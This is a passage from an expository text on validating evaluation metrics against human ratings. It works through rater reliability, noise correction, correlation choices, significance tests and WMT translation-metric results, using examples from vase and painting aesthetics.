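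Zouhar and colleagues tested side-by-side rating on translations from English into Japanese. When professional translators saw one translation at a time, they took 78 seconds per segment, and two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average. With three translations side by side, the time fell to 54 seconds and the difference to 17 points. Showing four translations brought no further improvement.

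Annotators gave a translation slightly lower scores when a stronger one was on the screen. A human translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three at a time. The experiment can't establish which position is right, but it shows that changing the screen layout can move a system two places. This matters when a test of a metric depends on the order of a few good systems.

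### Measuring agreement

An average difference of 17 points between raters is hard to interpret alone. It is modest if the translations deserve scores from 10 to 90, but it is larger than any real difference between them if they all deserve between 75 and 85. Measures of reliability therefore compare the disagreement between raters with the differences between the objects they rate.

Single-rater reliability is the reliability of one person's ratings rather than of an average. If raters are interchangeable, it equals the expected correlation between any two of them. The usual estimate is the intraclass correlation, which divides the variance of ratings into three parts: real differences between objects (V_o), differences in leniency between raters (V_r), and everything left over (V_e). It has two common versions:

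consistency = V_o / (V_o + V_e)

absolute agreement = V_o / (V_o + V_r + V_e)

Suppose one person rates three vases 2, 4 and 6, and another rates them 3, 5 and 7. Then V_o is 4, V_r is 0.5 and V_e is 0, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 4/4.5, or 0.89. Consistency is appropriate if everyone rates every vase, because a generous rater then raises all the scores equally. If different people rate different vases, absolute agreement is the right measure, because a vase can score higher just because a generous person rated it.

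Leniency can vary a lot even among trained professionals. In Freitag and colleagues' study, six translators rated Chinese-to-English translations. The strictest gave 6.27 error points per segment on average and the most lenient gave 3.50, although all six rated roughly the same number of translations from each system. Having the same people rate the same documents for every system removes much of this problem. Standardising each rater's scores before averaging them, as WMT did in 2020, also helps.

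Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that copes with missing ratings and any number of raters:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical ratings, D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same object. D_e is the average squared difference between two ratings picked at random from the whole set. In the vase example, D_o is 1 and D_e is 7, so alpha is 0.86. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random pairing would produce. With a different definition of "difference", the same formula works for ranks or categories, such as major and minor errors.

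All of these coefficients depend on the objects as well as the raters. The same people will have a lower reliability on vases that look almost identical than on a varied set, simply because V_o is smaller. A reliability figure from one collection therefore may not hold for another.

### How many raters

Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k raters, R_k, from that of a single rater, R₁:

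R_k = k R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) R₁)

In the vase study, Hübner and Ufken correlated each of their 60 raters with the mean of the other 59, and these correlations averaged 0.64. If the raters are interchangeable, this average should equal √(R₁ × R₅₉), where R₁ is the reliability of one rater and R₅₉ that of the mean of 59, because both are noisy measures of the same shared preference. Since R₅₉ is close to 1, squaring 0.64 gives a first estimate for R₁ of 0.41, and solving the equation exactly gives 0.42. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of all 60 then has a reliability of 60 × 0.42 / (1 + 59 × 0.42), or about 0.98.

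The same people also rated the five curves from which the vases were made, each shown as a single line. For the curves, the average correlation was only 0.26, which implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.08. That estimate is rough because each person's correlation is calculated from only five points. The table shows the formula's results for both sets of ratings.

| Raters per object | Reliability for vases | Reliability for single lines |
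|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

To reach 0.9, a researcher would need 13 raters for the vases and about 100 for the lines. A small pilot study is enough to estimate R₁ and avoid collecting too many or too few ratings.

If the aim is to compare systems by their average scores, money is usually better spent on rating more material than on adding raters per object, since errors also average out across sentences. Freitag and colleagues used their data to simulate smaller studies with one rating per sentence. They needed 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English to get a system ranking with an expected tau of at least 0.9 with the full results. With a fixed budget of 900 ratings, rating three consecutive sentences in each of many documents gave more accurate rankings than rating longer stretches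 of fewer documents.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

The attenuation formula gives the amount by which noise lowers a correlation, provided that the noise in the metric and the noise in the ratings are random and unrelated:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

"True r" here means the correlation the metric's scores and the human ratings would have if neither contained random error. A structural formula's scores contain none, so their reliability is 1. If the formula perfectly tracks what raters share, the ceiling on its observed correlation with the ratings is therefore the square root of the ratings' reliability. A language model that scores the same text differently on different runs has lower reliability.

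For the mean vase ratings, that ceiling is √0.98, or 0.99. Birkhoff's measure reached a correlation of 0.20. Dividing 0.20 by 0.99 still gives 0.20, so disagreement between the raters cannot explain the weak result. Other possible causes include the formula itself and the small number of vases.

Noise matters much more when the ratings are unreliable. Suppose a formula has a correlation of 0.30 with ratings whose reliability is 0.40. The ceiling is √0.40, or 0.63, and the corrected correlation is 0.30/0.63, or about 0.47. The formula would then account for 22 per cent of the variance in what the raters share, compared with 9 per cent if the raw correlation were used.

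This correction is easy to misuse. The most basic mistake is using the wrong reliability. The vase correlation used the mean rating of 60 people, so correcting it with the single-rater reliability of 0.42 would wrongly raise Birkhoff's 0.20 to 0.31. Reliability estimates are also uncertain, and a low estimate can produce an impossible correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.70 with a reliability of 0.40 "corrects" to 1.11.

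Correction also magnifies sampling error. With only 25 objects, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.62. Dividing by 0.63 widens the interval to −0.17 to 0.98, even if the reliability is known exactly. Both intervals include zero, so the data don't rule out that the formula is useless, even though the corrected correlation is 0.47.

More seriously, reliability includes any bias the raters share. If crowd workers all prefer literal translations, the formula counts that preference as part of true quality, and a metric that rewards literal wording will have a high corrected correlation because it shares their bias.

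It is best to report a corrected correlation next to the raw one, along with the reliability and how it was estimated. Collecting more ratings can test the correction. If the 0.40 in the example was the reliability of a single rater, averaging five raters per object should raise the reliability to 0.77 and the observed correlation from 0.30 to about 0.42. The correction doesn't affect the choice between two formulas tested on the same ratings, since it divides both correlations by the same number.

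### Shared and private taste

The 0.98 for the mean vase ratings means that another 60 people of the same kind would produce almost the same average. Individuals still differed in which vases they liked, and the agreement between two of them was only 0.42. The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp complained in 2006 that researchers on facial attractiveness had taken the high reliability of average ratings as proof that people share standards of beauty. In his own experiments, private taste influenced people's judgements of faces about as much as shared taste did.

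Separating private taste from noise requires asking people to rate the same objects twice. Suppose two viewers' ratings correlate at 0.42, while one viewer's first and second ratings correlate at 0.75. Then 42 per cent of the variance in a single set of ratings is shared taste, 33 per cent is private taste, which recurs for that viewer but not for others, and the remaining 25 per cent is noise. Hübner and Ufken collected only one rating of each vase from each person, so their data can't be used to separate private taste from noise.

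Zouhar and colleagues included some translations twice. When annotators saw one translation at a time, an annotator's two scores for the same translation differed by about 10 points, half the difference between two annotators' scores. Some of the disagreement between annotators therefore seems to come from stable personal standards, although an annotator who remembered the first score would also appear consistent.

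Private taste matters more for some kinds of object than for others. Edward Vessel and colleagues found in 2018 that people's tastes are more alike for faces and landscapes than for architecture and artworks. Hübner and Ufken see their results with vases as consistent with earlier evidence that people agree more about form than about the content of pictures. Average ratings are therefore likely to hide more disagreement in a study of paintings than in one of plain outlines.

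For example, Mallon and colleagues had 50 people, mostly students, rate 150 abstract paintings before the repeat ratings described above. They used a program to group viewers with similar preferences. They also measured each painting's self-similarity by comparing edge directions in 64 small sections with those in the whole picture.

Self-similarity had almost no correlation with the average beauty rating (0.02, once the scale is reversed so that higher means more beautiful). But when the viewers were split into six groups, the correlation was −0.41 in one group and 0.25 in another. The first group tended to dislike paintings whose parts resembled the whole, and the second tended to like them. These preferences largely disappeared in the average, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that self-similarity has nothing to do with beauty.

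The groups themselves are less certain. Mallon and colleagues tried dividing the viewers into between three and seven groups, and their statistical checks gave different answers for the best number. They then calculated more than 300 correlations between groups' ratings and properties of the pictures. Among so many, a correlation of 0.25 could easily occur by chance, but one of 0.41 could not. Three groups also kept similar preferences however many groups the viewers were divided into. Sorting new viewers by their ratings of one set of paintings and then testing them on another would provide stronger evidence for the groups.

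Mallon and colleagues also tried a version of Birkhoff's formula that replaces order with self-similarity and divides it by complexity. Its correlation with the average rating was −0.12 on the reversed scale, which was not statistically significant. Opposite tastes for self-similarity could be part of the reason.

Testing a metric against average ratings measures how well it predicts the average, not one person's taste. Even a metric that perfectly predicted the shared part of taste in the vase study would correlate at only √0.42, or 0.65, with a typical individual's ratings. Such a metric is good enough for choosing one vase for a public lobby. An online shop that recommends vases to individual customers would do better to collect several ratings from each customer and predict that person's taste.

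The average can also be the wrong target for a shop that sells to everyone. A vase that half the customers rate 7 and the other half rate 1 has the same average as a vase that everyone rates 4, but the first might sell well and the second not at all. A researcher can detect such cases by keeping the individual ratings, reporting their spread for each object, and calculating the metric's correlation separately for predefined groups of raters.

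## Computing the correlation

After collecting the ratings, a researcher must choose a correlation coefficient, whether to correlate single objects or averages, and which objects to compare with each other. Depending on these choices, the same scores can produce a correlation near 1 or near −1. Translation researchers have argued about these choices since BLEU appeared, mostly at WMT, which tests both translation metrics and translation systems. A system is anything that produces many objects, such as a potter who makes vases.

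### Single items and system averages

Averaging reduces the random noise in human ratings as well as in a metric's scores. Suppose that system quality has a variance of 1, and that the metric's score and the human rating for each translation both equal its system's quality plus independent noise with a variance of 9. Each set of scores then has a variance of 10. Quality is all they share, so their covariance is 1 and the item-level correlation is 1/10, or 0.10. Averaging n translations per system divides both noise variances by n, which gives

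r = 1 / (1 + 9/n)

| Translations per system | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The same metric is therefore almost useless for choosing between two translations and almost perfect for choosing between two systems.

The second conclusion fails if the metric favours one kind of system. Suppose it also adds a point to the score of every translation from half of the systems and subtracts a point from the rest, although the two halves are equally good on average. The item-level correlation falls only from 0.100 to 0.095, but the correlation between averages of 1,000 translations falls from 0.99 to 0.70, and averaging more translations cannot raise it above 0.71. The metric now ranks a favoured system above any unfavoured one that is less than two points better, which is a large margin when the standard deviation of quality is one point. An item-level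 test could easily miss this bias, even though it makes comparisons between the two kinds of system unreliable.

WMT faces a bias of this kind because some developers build a metric into their systems. A system may generate many candidate translations and keep the one that a metric scores highest, or the one that a metric rates most similar to the other candidates (minimum Bayes risk decoding). *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour both kinds of system, and that the human ranking will replace it.

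### Grouping

Pooling easy and hard texts can inflate an item-level correlation enough to hide that a metric ranks the candidate translations of every text backwards. The next table gives invented scores for three systems that each translated an easy text and a hard one.

| System | Easy text, human | Easy text, metric | Hard text, human | Hard text, metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 84 | 50 | 44 |
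| Q | 92 | 82 | 52 | 42 |
| R | 94 | 80 | 54 | 40 |

Pearson's r over all six translations is 0.99 because the metric and the human raters both score the hard text much lower. Among the three translations of either text, r is −1, as it is for the systems' average scores. For any one system, r across the two texts is 1.

A program that used this metric to pick the best of several candidates would choose the worst one every time. But the metric would be useful to a publisher who uses only one system and wants to know which of its translations to send to an editor, because that choice depends on the correlation within that system.

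Stefano Perrella and colleagues exposed this problem in 2024 with sentinel metrics, which are designed without information that a real metric needs. One takes only the source text as input. It gives every translation of a text the same score, so it can't rank them, but it can do well in a pooled test by predicting which texts are hard to translate. Perrella and colleagues recommended comparing only translations of the same text, and WMT now does this at item level.

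### Outliers and pairwise accuracy

BLEU's original validation used Pearson's r between system averages. *Tangled up in BLEU* showed that this correlation is highly sensitive to outliers, which are systems whose quality is far from that of the others. Suppose annotators give four good systems 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric gives them 42, 40, 43 and 41. A fifth system is terrible, and gets 40 from the annotators and 20 from the metric.

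| Measure | Four good systems | All five systems |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 50% | 70% |

The metric gives no information about the order of the four good systems. It gives a low score to the fifth, which anyone could see is terrible without a metric, and this is enough to raise r from 0 to 0.99. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) describes pairwise accuracy, which Tom Kocmi and colleagues proposed in 2021, as a response to the outlier problem. Pairwise accuracy limits the outlier's effect, because the bad system can contribute only four easy pairs out of ten, however bad it is. Those pairs still raise the result, so it is sensible to calculate any of these measures with and without the outliers.

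Pairwise accuracy has a weakness of its own. A pair of systems that the annotators separate by a hair counts as much as a pair with a huge gap, so the metric can lose a full point for reversing an order that the annotators themselves might reverse with another set of texts. Brian Thompson and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which compares how confidently the humans and the metric separate each pair:

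SPA = average over all pairs of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Each p comes from a permutation test. To test whether system A is better than system B, a program randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores on each text, then recalculates the gap between their averages. It repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which A's lead is at least as large as in the real data. It is near 0 if A is clearly better, near 1 if B is clearly better, and near 0.5 if there is no clear difference between them.

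If the human ratings give p = 0.02 and the metric gives p = 0.10, SPA scores the pair 0.92. If the metric instead gives p = 0.95, which strongly favors the opposite order, the score is only 0.07. When the human ratings barely separate two systems, with p = 0.45, and the metric gives p = 0.60, SPA scores the pair 0.85, while ordinary pairwise accuracy scores it 0 because the two orders differ.

At system level, WMT has used Spearman's, Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients at various times, then pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023 and soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) in 2024 and 2025. SPA is less suitable for metrics such as BLEU. Its permutation test averages the scores of single segments, whereas BLEU pools its word counts over the whole test set before dividing, so SPA tests an approximation of BLEU.

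### Ties

Annotators often give two translations of a sentence the same score, for instance when they find no errors in either. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that averages over many translations are rarely identical, so ties cause little trouble at system level. At item level, they can change the result a great deal.

Suppose annotators score five translations of one text and tie four of the ten pairs. A metric that returns many decimal places produces no ties, and it correctly orders five of the six pairs the annotators did not tie. If the researcher discards the human ties, the metric's accuracy is 5/6, or 83 per cent, with no penalty for scoring equally good translations differently. If the metric must also predict the ties, its accuracy is 5/10, or 50 per cent.

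Daniel Deutsch and colleagues proposed a compromise called tie calibration in 2023. The researcher treats two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. In the example, a threshold might produce metric ties for three of the four pairs that humans tied, but also for one pair that the metric had ordered correctly. Accuracy would then be (4 + 3)/10, or 70 per cent.

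Kendall's tau-b handles ties differently. It subtracts disagreements from agreements and divides the result by √(m × h), where m is the number of pairs without a tie in the metric's scores and h is the number without a tie in the human ratings. Without a threshold, the example gives (5 − 1)/√(10 × 6), or 0.52. The *Speech Translation Metrics track* at IWSLT 2026, a contest for metrics of translated speech, uses tau-b within each source item and SPA for systems.

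Tie calibration uses a threshold that can add ties to a metric's scores but can't break existing ones. This matters for automated graders because a language model that gives most translations either 85 or 90 out of 100 will tie many pairs that the annotators separate.

### The WMT results of 2025

WMT's 2025 evaluation covered 48 metrics, 12 of them general-purpose language models that were prompted but not trained for the task. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports average results over the 14 language pairs that had human reference translations, with around 20 translation systems in each. The table gives SPA at system level and tie-calibrated accuracy at item level for some of the metrics.

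| Metric | Basis of the score | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model with a prompt | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model, OpenAI's o3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Claude 4 | Language model with a prompt | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| chrF | Character sequences shared with the reference | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| BLEU | Word sequences shared with the reference | 0.77 | 0.54 |
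| COMET-22 | Model trained on earlier WMT ratings | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Sentinel-src | Source text only | 0.51 | 0.19 |

The two sentinels are baselines for interpreting low scores. Sentinel-src can't tell any two systems apart, so its p-value should always be about 0.5, which gives an SPA of about 0.5 when the human verdicts are clear. COMETKiwi, a trained metric that doesn't use references, averaged 0.53, so it added very little at system level. At item level, sentinel-src ties every pair, so it is right only when the annotators also tied the pair. Its score of 0.19 is therefore roughly the share of pairs that the annotators tied.

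Sentinel-cand's result is more worrying. The metric never sees the source or the reference, so it can't measure accuracy, yet its item-level score was higher than that of all 12 general-purpose language models. Lavie and colleagues note that the sentinels ranked low overall, as they should. But since Sentinel-cand beat GPT-4.1 at the item level, the item-level test may be measuring something other than the ability to judge a translation. Coarse scores, and the ties they produce, could partly explain the result. The language models' weak item-level results are therefore poor evidence that they can't judge single translations.

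The older metrics did better than in other recent years, and Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why. The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult texts, divided them into fewer, longer segments and added more languages. Switching from SPA to ordinary pairwise accuracy hardly changed any metric's score, so the new coefficient was not the cause.

The quality of the references had a larger effect. The annotators ranked the human reference alone in first place in five language pairs and around the middle in three others. The system-level scores of BLEU and four similar metrics were 0.14 to 0.16 lower in the second group than in the first, while those of six language models that used no reference were 0.14 to 0.20 higher. The two groups contain different languages, so the references may not account for the whole difference, but a metric that scores translations by their similarity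 to a mediocre reference should do worse.

Lavie and colleagues also checked for bias towards systems tuned on a metric by recalculating SPA using only translation systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's score rose from 0.71 to 0.77, and several similar metrics also improved, while BLEU stayed at 0.77. This fits the idea that developers had tuned their systems on COMET and similar metrics. However, the largest gain was 0.11 for sentinel-cand, which developers had little reason to tune on. It was trained on WMT ratings, as COMET was, and may favour some of the same translations. Part of the improvement could also come from ranking a different set of systems.

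Another of their analyses shows how bias affects statistical significance. With enough text, a difference in metric scores can be statistically significant even if people would not notice it. A BLEU difference of 0.87 between two systems had an 80 per cent chance of being statistically significant, meaning that it would probably persist on new texts of the same kind. But the difference had to reach 3.0 for them to be 80 per cent confident that the human scores would also differ significantly. For GPT-4.1, which scored translations out of 100, the corresponding figures were 1.5 and 6.1.

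WMT will present its 2026 results in Budapest on 28 and 29 October. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings with the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". The figures will be hard to compare with those of 2025, because WMT has changed the languages, the rating method and the references. Most references will now be machine translations corrected by people, or translations generated and selected by a program. A corrected translation keeps much of the wording of the system that produced it, so metrics that match words could favour that system and similar ones.

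The new task of picking out error-free translations also needs a different coefficient, since both the prediction and the human verdict are a yes or a no. WMT uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's r with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Suppose 30 of 100 translations are error-free, and a metric marks 20 as error-free, 15 of them correctly. It classifies 80 of the 100 correctly, and the coefficient is 0.49. A program that marked none as error-free would classify 70 correctly, nearly as many, but would get no credit under the Matthews coefficient.

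### An interval for one correlation

A correlation from a small sample could easily have come out differently. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate range. It converts r to a quantity z whose sampling error is close to normal and depends only on the number of objects, n:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

The researcher takes z plus and minus 1.96 standard errors and converts the two ends back to correlations. For the 25 vases of Hübner and Ufken, the standard error is 1/√22, or 0.213. Birkhoff's measure had r = 0.20, so z is 0.203 and its range is −0.215 to 0.621, which converts to a 95 per cent interval of −0.21 to 0.55 for the correlation. For Staudek's extended measure, with r = 0.48, the interval is 0.10 to 0.74.

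These intervals are wide. Birkhoff's measure might be useless, or it might account for 30 per cent of the variance in ratings of vases like these. The extended measure might account for anything from 1 to 55 per cent. Fisher's method also assumes that both variables are roughly normal, which is false for a measure that takes only two values, so the first interval is only a rough guide.

At system level, studies of translation metrics are often not much larger than the vase study, because a system-level correlation has one point per system. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) uses data from WMT's 2023 evaluation that contained between 557 and 1,976 segments per language pair but only 12 to 15 systems. With 12 systems, an r of 0.90 has a confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.97.

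A confidence interval doesn't show whether the sample was badly chosen. BLEU's original correlation of 0.99 over five systems has a reassuring interval, from 0.85 to almost 1, because Fisher's formula doesn't account for the wide gap between the human translators and the machines in the sample.

### Comparing two metrics

The correlation of 0.48 for the extended measure is significantly different from zero, and the 0.20 for Birkhoff's original is not. This doesn't show that the extended measure is significantly better, because neither test compares the two correlations with each other. The overlapping intervals don't show that the measures are equally good either, because both correlations come from the same vases and ratings. A sample that happens to raise one correlation is likely to raise the other, and this shared error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

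Williams's test for dependent correlations takes this into account. Write r₁ and r₂ for the two metrics' correlations with the ratings, r₁₂ for their correlation with each other, and m for the average of r₁ and r₂:

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₁₂)³)]

D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

With 25 vases, t must exceed about 2.07 for significance at the 5 per cent level. If the two measures were uncorrelated with each other, t would be 1.05. If they correlated at 0.5, it would be 1.49, and at 0.8 it would be 2.52. The difference between 0.20 and 0.48 is therefore significant only if the two measures correlate at about 0.73 or more. Someone who reports two metrics' correlations with human ratings should also report the correlation between the metrics, so that readers can do the test.

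A paired bootstrap also gives an interval for the difference between the two correlations, but it makes fewer assumptions and works for any coefficient. A program draws 25 vases at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates both correlations on this draw and records the difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95 per cent of the differences is the interval. Drawing separate vases for each measure would lose the advantage of having tested both measures on the same vases.

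WMT compares metrics with a permutation test. It randomly exchanges the two metrics' scores, up to 1,000 times, and counts how often the exchanged data produce a difference as large as the real one. Metrics that the test can't separate from the leader share first place, and the procedure repeats for the remaining metrics. In 2025 SPA yielded 20 such groups and ordinary pairwise accuracy only 10, although the scores were nearly the same. This finer resolution is SPA's main practical benefit. The grouping is still a little arbitrary because, as Lavie and colleagues acknowledge, two metrics that the test can't separate can land in different groups.

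### Objects, systems or raters

A bootstrap can resample the objects, the systems that made them or the people who rated them, depending on what the researcher wants to claim. In machine translation, resampling texts shows how much a metric's result would vary if the same systems had translated other texts. That is enough for a company choosing between two systems it already has. To claim that the metric will rank future systems correctly, a researcher has to resample systems. The interval will usually be much wider, because there are only a dozen or two systems. To cover both sources of uncertainty, a program can resample both systems and texts in each round. It should leave out pairs that contain two copies of the same system, because metrics aren't needed for comparing a system with itself.

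The choice of raters matters most when there are few of them. Six other translators might have ranked the closest systems in Freitag and colleagues' study differently. For the vases, a new sample of 60 raters would change little, because the mean ratings have a reliability of 0.98.

The worst mistake is to resample individual ratings as if they were independent. Hübner and Ufken collected 1,500 ratings, one from each of 60 people for each of 25 vases. Given a single-rater reliability of 0.42, Birkhoff's measure would correlate with the individual ratings at about 0.13. Fisher's formula with n = 1,500 gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.18, which excludes zero and makes a weak correlation look well established. But the measure has been tested on only 25 vases, and adding raters would not change that.

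The 25 vases are all variations on one S-shaped outline, so resampling them with a bootstrap shows only how the result might vary within that family. Finding out whether it holds for jugs, bowls and bottles would require a new sample.

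## Interpreting a weak correlation

Someone choosing between two vases needs to know how often a metric picks the one that people prefer. If the scores and the ratings are both normally distributed, and the relation between them is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation gives the answer:

probability of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The arcsine is in radians. The formula comes from comparing two randomly chosen objects. If we subtract the first object's score and rating from the second's, the two differences correlate at r over many such pairs, just as the scores and ratings do. The metric orders a pair correctly when both differences have the same sign, and the formula gives the probability of that.

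The last column of the table gives the expected human rating of the highest-scoring of ten objects, in standard deviations above the average object.

| r | Variance accounted for | Pairs in the right order | Expected rating of the top scorer of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 4% | 56% | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% | 0.46 |
| 0.48 | 23% | 66% | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 75% | 1.08 |
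| 0.90 | 81% | 86% | 1.38 |

Birkhoff's measure had a correlation of 0.20 with the vase ratings, and Staudek's extended version had a correlation of 0.48. A normally distributed metric with a correlation of 0.20 would order 56 pairs in 100 correctly, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Birkhoff's measure also gives many pairs of vases the same score, so it can't order those pairs. The sample is too small to show whether Birkhoff's measure does better than chance, since the confidence interval of −0.21 to 0.55 corresponds to a range of 43 to 69 pairs in 100.

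A metric is more likely to put two objects in the right order when their scores are far apart. If the scores are two standard deviations apart, a metric with a correlation of 0.48 orders the objects correctly 78 per cent of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.20 does so 61 per cent of the time.

Words such as "weak" or "important" are a poor substitute for these figures. Bartho, Thoemmes and Redies (2023), in *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality*, correlated 20 measurements of images with people's ratings in 12 collections of pictures. The correlations ran from −0.34 to 0.39, and the paper described them as "weak to moderate". Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetics Without Semantics*, found a correlation of −0.34 between the symmetry of nature photographs and their ratings, and called it "important". With its sign reversed, a measurement with a correlation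 of −0.34 would order about 61 pairs of pictures in 100 correctly.

### Significant but small

A significance test shows only whether a correlation of zero is plausible, and in a large sample even a tiny correlation will be significant. Hoenig (2006), in *Computational Aesthetics and Visual Preference*, measured the complexity of 1,958 photographs from an online community, using filters that imitate cells in the early stages of human vision. The strongest correlation between complexity and users' aesthetic ratings was 0.164, which was significant at the 1 per cent level. With that many photographs, any correlation above about 0.06 would have been significant at that level.

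With a correlation of 0.164, a metric orders about 55 in 100 pairs of photographs correctly. It is even less useful for predicting a photograph's rating. The typical error of a straight-line prediction is √(1 − r²) times the error from guessing the average rating every time, so here the error is only 1.4 per cent smaller. Hoenig also trained models that combined several measurements, but these did only a few per cent better than guessing the average.

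*The perceived beauty of art is not strongly calibrated* (Swartz, Skelton and colleagues, 2024) analysed beauty ratings of 785 Western oil paintings. About 20 people, mostly students in Jena, Germany, had rated each painting from 1 to 100. A regression on measurements of the paintings' colour, contrast and spatial patterns accounted for 14.7 per cent of the variance in the average ratings.

To find out how much of the model's fit could be luck, Swartz and colleagues reassigned the ratings to the paintings at random, fitted the model again, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 95 per cent of these shuffles, the model accounted for no more than 2.8 per cent of the variance, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the 14.7 per cent it accounted for with the real ratings.

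The result is still small. The model's predictions have a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, equivalent to ranking about 63 pairs in 100 correctly. Even that may be slightly inflated, because the model was predicting the same ratings used to fit it. Bartho and colleagues repeatedly fitted their models to half of the images and tested them on the other half. Their measurements accounted for 11 per cent of the variance in beauty ratings of 500 paintings from the same collection. In a separate analysis of 519 portraits, Swartz and colleagues accounted for only 5.8 per cent. This is also significant, since the 95th percentile of the shuffles was 4.3 per cent, but it is equivalent to ranking only 58 pairs in 100 correctly.

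Beating shuffled data also doesn't confirm the theory behind a metric. Swartz and colleagues tested whether people find art beautiful when its colours and patterns resemble the scenes of daily life. Eight people in and around Brighton, England, wore head-mounted cameras during their day, producing 5,406 images. The researchers calculated how far each painting departed from the average scene. These distances accounted for 9.0 per cent of the variance in beauty ratings, well above the 2.9 per cent for shuffled ratings. But distances from reference values picked at random from the paintings' own measurements did about as well on average. The significant result therefore did not support the idea that everyday scenes are special.

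### Something missing from the metric

The most obvious explanation for a weak correlation is that people judge something the metric doesn't measure. Swartz and colleagues suggest that meaning and content matter greatly to the beauty of paintings. Noise in the ratings can't account for most of the 85 per cent of variance left unexplained. Even if two people's ratings correlated at only 0.10, the mean of 20 people's ratings would have a reliability of 0.69, so noise and individual taste would make up less than a third of the variance in the averages.

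A low correlation doesn't show which quality the metric misses. Researchers can test a candidate by measuring it and checking whether it predicts the part of the ratings that the metric doesn't. Bartho and colleagues did something similar when they added information from a neural network trained to recognise objects to their own 20 measurements. Across 14 sets of ratings, the measurements alone explained 12 per cent of the variance on average, and adding the network's information raised this to 17 per cent. The measurements had therefore missed something relevant, possibly the content of the pictures, but the combination still left 83 per cent unexplained.

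Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023) tested a more personal predictor in *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks*. They asked 33 people to rate 148 artworks for appeal, and then for how closely each work related to their own experiences and identity. This self-relevance accounted for 28 per cent of the variance in appeal, and image features for 8 per cent. However, people might have decided that a picture related to them because they already liked it, which weakens the comparison.

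Vessel and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied the self-relevance of the pictures. For each of 45 participants, they chose photographs that matched the person's memories, interests and identities, then used a program to render them in the styles of existing artworks. Participants found the pictures made for them more appealing than matched pictures made for someone else. This is much better evidence that self-relevance affects appeal. A developer could add a measure of content to a metric, but no metric that uses only the image can close the whole gap, because self-relevance depends on the viewer.

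### Too few distinct values

Birkhoff's measure took only two values for the vases, and having so few values limits how high a metric's correlation with ratings can be. If ratings are normally distributed, a metric that perfectly separates the better half of the objects from the worse half has a correlation of 0.80 with them. With three equal groups in the right order the correlation is 0.89, and with five it is 0.94. Uneven groups lower the limit further, to 0.58 for a metric that only picks out the best tenth.

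A good metric's correlation therefore rarely falls to 0.20 just because the metric has few values. A result so far below the limit means that many objects are in the wrong group. Scoring the same features on a finer scale, as Staudek did when he gave vases partial credit, can show whether an all-or-nothing rule caused the errors.

### A narrow range of quality

A metric can also look weak because the objects in the test are too similar. Suppose a metric's scores correlate at 0.80 with ratings of all kinds of vases, and the ratings have a variance of 1. The metric accounts for 0.64 of this variance, and the other 0.36 is scatter around the regression line. A researcher then tests the metric on a narrower selection, in which the standard deviation of its scores is 40 per cent as large. The variance it accounts for shrinks to 0.64 × 0.4², or 0.10, but the scatter remains 0.36. The metric's share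 is now 0.10/0.46, or 22 per cent, so the correlation falls to 0.47.

In general, if selection reduces the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction u of its original value, then

restricted r = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula assumes that the relation is linear and that the scatter is the same all along it. It also works in reverse, so entering 0.47 for r and 2.5 (1/0.4) for u gives 0.80 again. A researcher who suspects a narrow range can find u by running the metric on a wider set of objects, without collecting any ratings.

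Whether to use the corrected correlation depends on what the metric is for. A shop that will use it to choose among similar vases should go by the uncorrected 0.47, because that figure describes how well the metric works on such vases. The corrected 0.80 is relevant to a potter who wants to sort everything that comes out of the kiln.

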